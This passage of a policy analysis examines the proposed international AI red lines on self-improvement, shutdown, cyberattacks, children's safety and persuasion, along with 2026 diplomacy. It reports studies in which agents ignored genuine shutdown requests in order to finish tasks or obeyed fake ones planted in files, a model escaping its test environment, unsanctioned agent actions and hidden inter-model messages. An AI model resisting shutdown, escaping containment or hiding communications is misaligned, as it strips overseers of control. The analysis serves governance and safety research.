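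AI companies already use models to write code, help design hardware and run evaluations, as a participant in the launch discussion pointed out. None of this would breach the campaign's red line, because the companies authorised the work.

A stricter reading that counts only fully autonomous improvement would cover even less. *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and concluded that current agents work more like "engineering optimizers" than autonomous researchers. The agents could still suggest practical directions and build working solutions within limited research tasks. People could therefore keep choosing the research questions while AI did much of the work of answering them, and a ban on only fully autonomous improvement would not apply.

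Two of the Global Call's organisers have since asked governments to go further. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", including work that a company has authorised. It objects that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and asks governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings independently.

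The statement does not propose a number for the threshold. It had far fewer supporters than the original call, with 22 organisations and nine individuals listed by 28 September.

The exception for authorised work also weakens the campaign's answer to a complaint about superintelligence. In the launch discussion, a critic asked why the examples did not mention AI that surpasses people as much as people surpass animals. Bans on particular weapons or on copying might do little to restrain such a system. Segerie answered that a red line also has to cover the systems that would come before superintelligence, and that this is why the list includes self-improvement. The critic was not satisfied, because a person who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions might barely slow it down. The critic suggested drawing the line at a measured level of ability in long, real-world tasks.

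Segerie's answer does not work for the launch wording, because a manager could authorise every step towards superintelligence. It would work better for the limit proposed in the September statement. A capability threshold would also close the authorisation loophole, but governments would have to agree on which tests to trust.

### The termination principle

The last behaviour-based example goes back to the Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations supported in 2018. The guidelines require an institution that runs an AI system to shut it down if the institution can no longer keep it under human control. For example, if a power company used AI to balance its grid and its engineers could no longer correct the system's decisions, the company would have to switch the system off.

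That duty is of little use if the off switch does not work. The campaign therefore moved the obligation from the operator to the developer, who has to ensure, before anything goes wrong, that the operator will be able to stop the system. Its red line prohibits developing AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" if people lose meaningful control over them.

The word "immediately" is risky because a grid controller or an autopilot that stops abruptly may cause the accident that the rule should prevent. Engineers would want a safe way to hand over control first. The line could also be far stricter than it looks for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them and nobody can switch off every copy. Read literally, it might ban publishing the weights of any model capable enough to escape human control, though nothing in the campaign's FAQ suggests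 that the campaign intended this.

Recent tests focus more narrowly on whether a model stops when someone tells it to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the agents a way to check that each request came from their real operator. Across 63,000 tests on seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with software developers. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and gave finishing the job as their reason.

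The results were much worse when the agents could not check who was asking. The researchers also hid false shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their work. The correct response to these requests was to carry on. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, request verifiable | Did not comply, request not verifiable | Stopped for a false request |
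|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini usually obeyed real requests but also stopped for most of the false ones, so an attacker could disable it with a line of text. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests, but also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones when it could not verify them. A rule on termination would therefore need to specify who may give the order and how the system can recognise them, which the campaign's sentence does not do.

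Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. In an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models learned partway through a task that their next step would trigger a shutdown, and some still managed to carry on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that the dilemmas are artificial, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often resistance happens in real use. *ShutdownMod* partly addresses this criticism by using recordings of ordinary work, but it samples only software tasks.

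*The Law of Stop* also points out that a model's refusal to stop is only text until some other program acts on it. An operator who controls the computer can end the program whatever the model writes, so a model that ignores 3% of requests is unreliable but can still be terminated. It becomes impossible to terminate if it can also put working copies of itself on machines that the operator does not control. The red line on termination therefore depends heavily on the one on replication, and regulators would learn more from testing the two abilities together than from testing either alone.

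### Who would have to comply

Like the weapons line, the campaign's lines on replication and shutdown restrict what companies do, by prohibiting "development", "deployment" or both. The sample lines in the World Economic Forum article restrict what AI systems do, such as the line that they "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The campaign's wording is easier to turn into law because a court can fine a company but not an AI system.

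Each line's verb also determines when it applies. Only the replication line covers both development and deployment. The weapons line covers only deployment, so a company could build a model that gives excellent advice on pathogens and keep it in-house, unless negotiators count internal use as deployment. The termination line covers only development so, taken literally, it would not stop a company from deploying a system that can't be shut down if someone else built it.

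The campaign lists impersonation as a use of AI and the World Economic Forum article lists it as a behaviour, so who must comply cannot be decided from the label alone. A model's developer can train it to admit that it is a machine. A business that rents the model can add a notice to its website but may be unable to stop the model from claiming to be human in conversation. A treaty would probably need to bind both companies on impersonation. On replication and shutdown, it would have to start with the developer, who can test for these abilities before a customer uses the model.

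## The revised list of 2026 and what governments did with it: cyberattacks, children's safety and mass persuasion

By the end of July 2026, the campaign had expanded its list from eight examples to ten. The two new lines cover children's safety and large-scale persuasion, and the campaign classes both as uses of AI. It also added three specific cases to the line on cyberattacks. Much of the new wording closely resembles the report of a closed-door discussion that The Future Society, one of the campaign's organisers, held in London in December 2025.

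### The Athens Roundtable

The discussion was part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference series on AI and the rule of law. In it, 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from AI companies, government safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO, discussed which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the red lines they considered but says these "do not represent full consensus", only ideas that gathered notable support.

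| Subject | Athens report | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Child-rights impact assessments before a model may interact with minors | The same assessments before companies deploy child-facing systems |
| Contact with children | Ban on "hidden or manipulative interactions" | Ban on "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors" |
| Monitoring | Required after release, because harms are "cumulative and interaction-driven" | Required after release, because harms are "cumulative" |
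| Persuasion | Ban on deploying systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities | Ban on deploying such systems when someone uses them to manipulate large populations |
| Software flaws | AI exploits them at a speed that "outpaces defensive capabilities" | AI exploits them in a way that "outpaces defensive patching cycles" |

The campaign left out several other proposals. Participants had discussed banning models that can hide messages to one another inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. They had also discussed bans on AI deciding criminal sentences, AI encouraging self-harm, and giving models direct control of power grids or water systems.

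The ban on hidden messages would have restored part of the Beijing statement's red line on deception, which the campaign had dropped. But the participants described such messages as nearly impossible to detect with conventional monitoring, so a regulator would struggle to enforce the ban. The ban on AI sentencing would be much easier to enforce, because a court knows who or what decided a sentence. The campaign probably omitted it more because of its focus on large-scale harm than because of concerns about enforcement.

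### Cyberattacks

At launch, the cyber line prohibited only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The revised version says that this includes "at minimum" three cases:

- **Mass social engineering:** novices use AI to trick large numbers of people into giving up passwords or other credentials.
- **Autonomous attacks:** AI carries out every stage of an attack on well-defended critical infrastructure, from finding a way in to doing the damage.
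- **Exploits that outpace patches:** AI finds and exploits zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, systematically faster than defenders can fix them.

These cases are more specific than the launch wording, but they do not fit together well. Stealing passwords from the public need not threaten infrastructure. The third case depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so a model could cross the line because software companies became slower at issuing patches.

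AI had probably made the first case possible before the Global Call began. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% clicked a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic ones. The experiment did not test whether novices could run such a phishing campaign on a large scale. The Global Call gives no number for "mass".

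The evidence on autonomous attacks is more mixed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people made the main decisions and only a few of the attacks succeeded. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The model completed all 32 steps of an attack in three of ten attempts. It failed to finish a separate test on industrial control systems, which are closer to what the campaign means by infrastructure.

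Some agents have since attacked real systems without being told to. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten test runs. These incidents show that agents can get into outside systems, but neither involved hardened critical infrastructure.

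The third case may be the closest to reality. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that developers had so far patched less than 1% of them. At least for a time, the model had found vulnerabilities faster than developers fixed them. But Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first, and the campaign's line permits that kind of controlled release.

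The campaign wants to build its thresholds on the companies' own safety frameworks. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable". The Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ quotes OpenAI's rule for models with critical cyber capability, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This is the nearest thing to a red line in the industry, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model is critical and sets the standard for ending the halt. In the April 2025 version of its framework, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

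Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested that regulators start by checking whether companies keep these promises. That would be quicker than negotiating new thresholds, but a company could still avoid a breach by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their rules on replication.

### Children's safety

The red line on children would prohibit using AI to generate child sexual abuse material, and prohibit AI from facilitating hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. It would also require developers of child-facing systems to assess the effects on children's rights before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. This requirement is more like ordinary product regulation than a red line, since a system that passes the assessment may go on sale.

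Abuse imagery should be the easiest item on the list to agree on, because most countries already treat it as a crime. The open question is who must prevent it. The campaign classes generating it as a use of AI, which puts the responsibility mainly on the person who makes the image. The Athens version would bind the developer by prohibiting publicly deployed systems from being able to generate such images. This is the better approach because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce these images, while people may generate them wherever the model is available.

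Testing for that ability is awkward, since a tester who succeeds has created illegal material. In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal exception for authorised testers.

The first large cases concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on the social network X. X then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Both regulators were enforcing laws on online platforms, which allow them to punish X for failing to manage the risk but do not determine whether a company may release a model with this ability.

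Manipulation is harder to define than abuse imagery. The Future Society gives the fairly clear example of a system that encourages a child to hide their conversations from a parent. A chatbot that tells a child it missed them is a harder case, and many companies earn money by keeping users engaged.

Some Athens participants wanted strict bans to protect children. Others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression and association, deprive them of individual tutoring, or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. Companies might also withdraw from countries with strict rules. Assessing products before release addresses some of these concerns because it keeps unsafe ones from children without banning AI for everyone under 18.

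Governments have made some progress on children's safety. In July 2026, states and UN agencies launched a coalition on children's rights and AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. 5Rights, a children's rights charity whose founder signed the Global Call, had campaigned for the coalition and describes the launch in *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*.

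### Superhuman persuasion

A system crosses the persuasion line only if it is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and somebody uses it to manipulate large populations at the same time, for example before an election. A health ministry could therefore deploy an extremely persuasive chatbot to help people stop smoking. A government could also flood another country with millions of messages from a model that is only as persuasive as a good copywriter without crossing the line, and this is much closer to how influence operations work today.

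The two conditions also create a timing problem. The line prohibits deployment, but a developer about to release a model can only measure its abilities and cannot know how every customer will use it. The Athens version avoided this by barring a system from public release if it could shift users' beliefs, or make them emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of them. That version would stop dangerous models earlier, but it would also ban some that have good uses.

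Recent experiments suggest that AI is already persuasive enough to matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little, although the campaign singles out "hyper-personalized disinformation". The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

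A second experiment, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots before real elections. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier US campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

Neither experiment compared the models with professional campaigners, so neither shows that AI has passed "human expert levels". Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. In their online quiz with 1,242 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering players towards right or wrong answers than people who earned a bonus for doing so. But those people were ordinary participants, and results from a quiz may not carry over to an election.

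The Athens participants disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation. They suggested studies that compare what people can achieve alone, people with AI, and AI by itself. Such studies could measure a model's ability, but harm is harder to prove because people react differently and the effects may take months to appear. Several participants feared that governments would never deal with harms that build up slowly if they waited for the "quantifiable evidence" the industry asks for. That concern is reasonable, but the campaign's own red line also depends on such evidence, because it requires a capability that "demonstrably" exceeds that of experts.

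### Six domains and twenty jurisdictions

The campaign held six workshops in five countries over six months. It reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance and human impersonation are on the revised list but not among the six. Nuclear command is not among the six either, unless it counts as a form of loss of control.

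The Athens session was not fully independent of the campaign. The Future Society writes that the campaign's earlier work "directly informed" the session, and the same organisations were behind the whole series. The Athens participants also identified autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice, as areas that need red lines. The six areas are therefore a fair summary of what people in the campaign's network worry about, but weaker evidence of what governments would accept.

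Schwab and colleagues studied the AI policies that 20 "middle powers" have adopted or drafted. These are jurisdictions with no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They recorded where they found no provisions as well as where they found some, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

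Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. The campaign's six areas cover only 43% of the total, partly because they leave out surveillance, where the EU already has binding bans. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities.

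No prohibition in the study sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56% do not provide for anyone to detect a breach. That share is higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39. Governments also address the same danger in different ways. On loss of control, the United Arab Emirates forbids AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, New South Wales asks about limits on replication and functioning off switches, and India wants human approval for critical actions.

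The gaps partly result from the study's method. The researchers excluded defence and national security, so the study cannot show how these countries treat autonomous weapons. They also excluded most laws that do not mention AI, even though a hacker who uses an AI agent still breaks ordinary computer crime law. The study is not independent of the campaign either, since one of the researchers works at The Future Society and they thank both of the campaign's lead organisers in the acknowledgements. But its main finding is inconvenient for the organisers, because negotiators would have plenty of national law to build on for surveillance and children's safety but almost none for the most catastrophic risks.

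### The diplomacy of 2026

The campaign hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. The summit's declaration had 86 signatories, including the US and China, but contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The campaign's FAQ then planned a consultation in Geneva in July and, by the end of the year, a UN resolution or ministerial statement to open treaty negotiations. Under this plan, negotiations would only have started by the date when the Call's signatories wanted the red lines in operation.

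Political interest grew quickly in the autumn. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already used the campaign's language on 7 September in *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), his opening statement to the Human Rights Council. He asked countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines". He said that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, but he did not list any red lines for AI in general. He also backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement.

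Two weeks later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 20 other leaders and ministers. It asks companies to adopt independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The appeal does not specify the thresholds or prohibit anything. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the leaders of the US, China, France or the UK. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

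The leaders behind the appeal see the United States as the largest obstacle. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that these leaders described Washington as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives its stock market and economic growth. Støre said he heard President Trump arguing that only beating China matters. This account of American policy comes from a rival camp, but it fits the US votes against the resolutions on nuclear command and autonomous weapons.

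On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue it. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September appeal, as reported in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But judging by Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's Call to Action concentrated on investment in AI capacity in the Global South, where many poorer countries want access to computing power at least as much as they want limits on it.

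By early December, governments had not agreed on a binding international text that adopts any of the ten examples. The closest they had come was the General Assembly's non-binding resolution on nuclear command. The last opportunity on the Athens participants' calendar for 2026 is the G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
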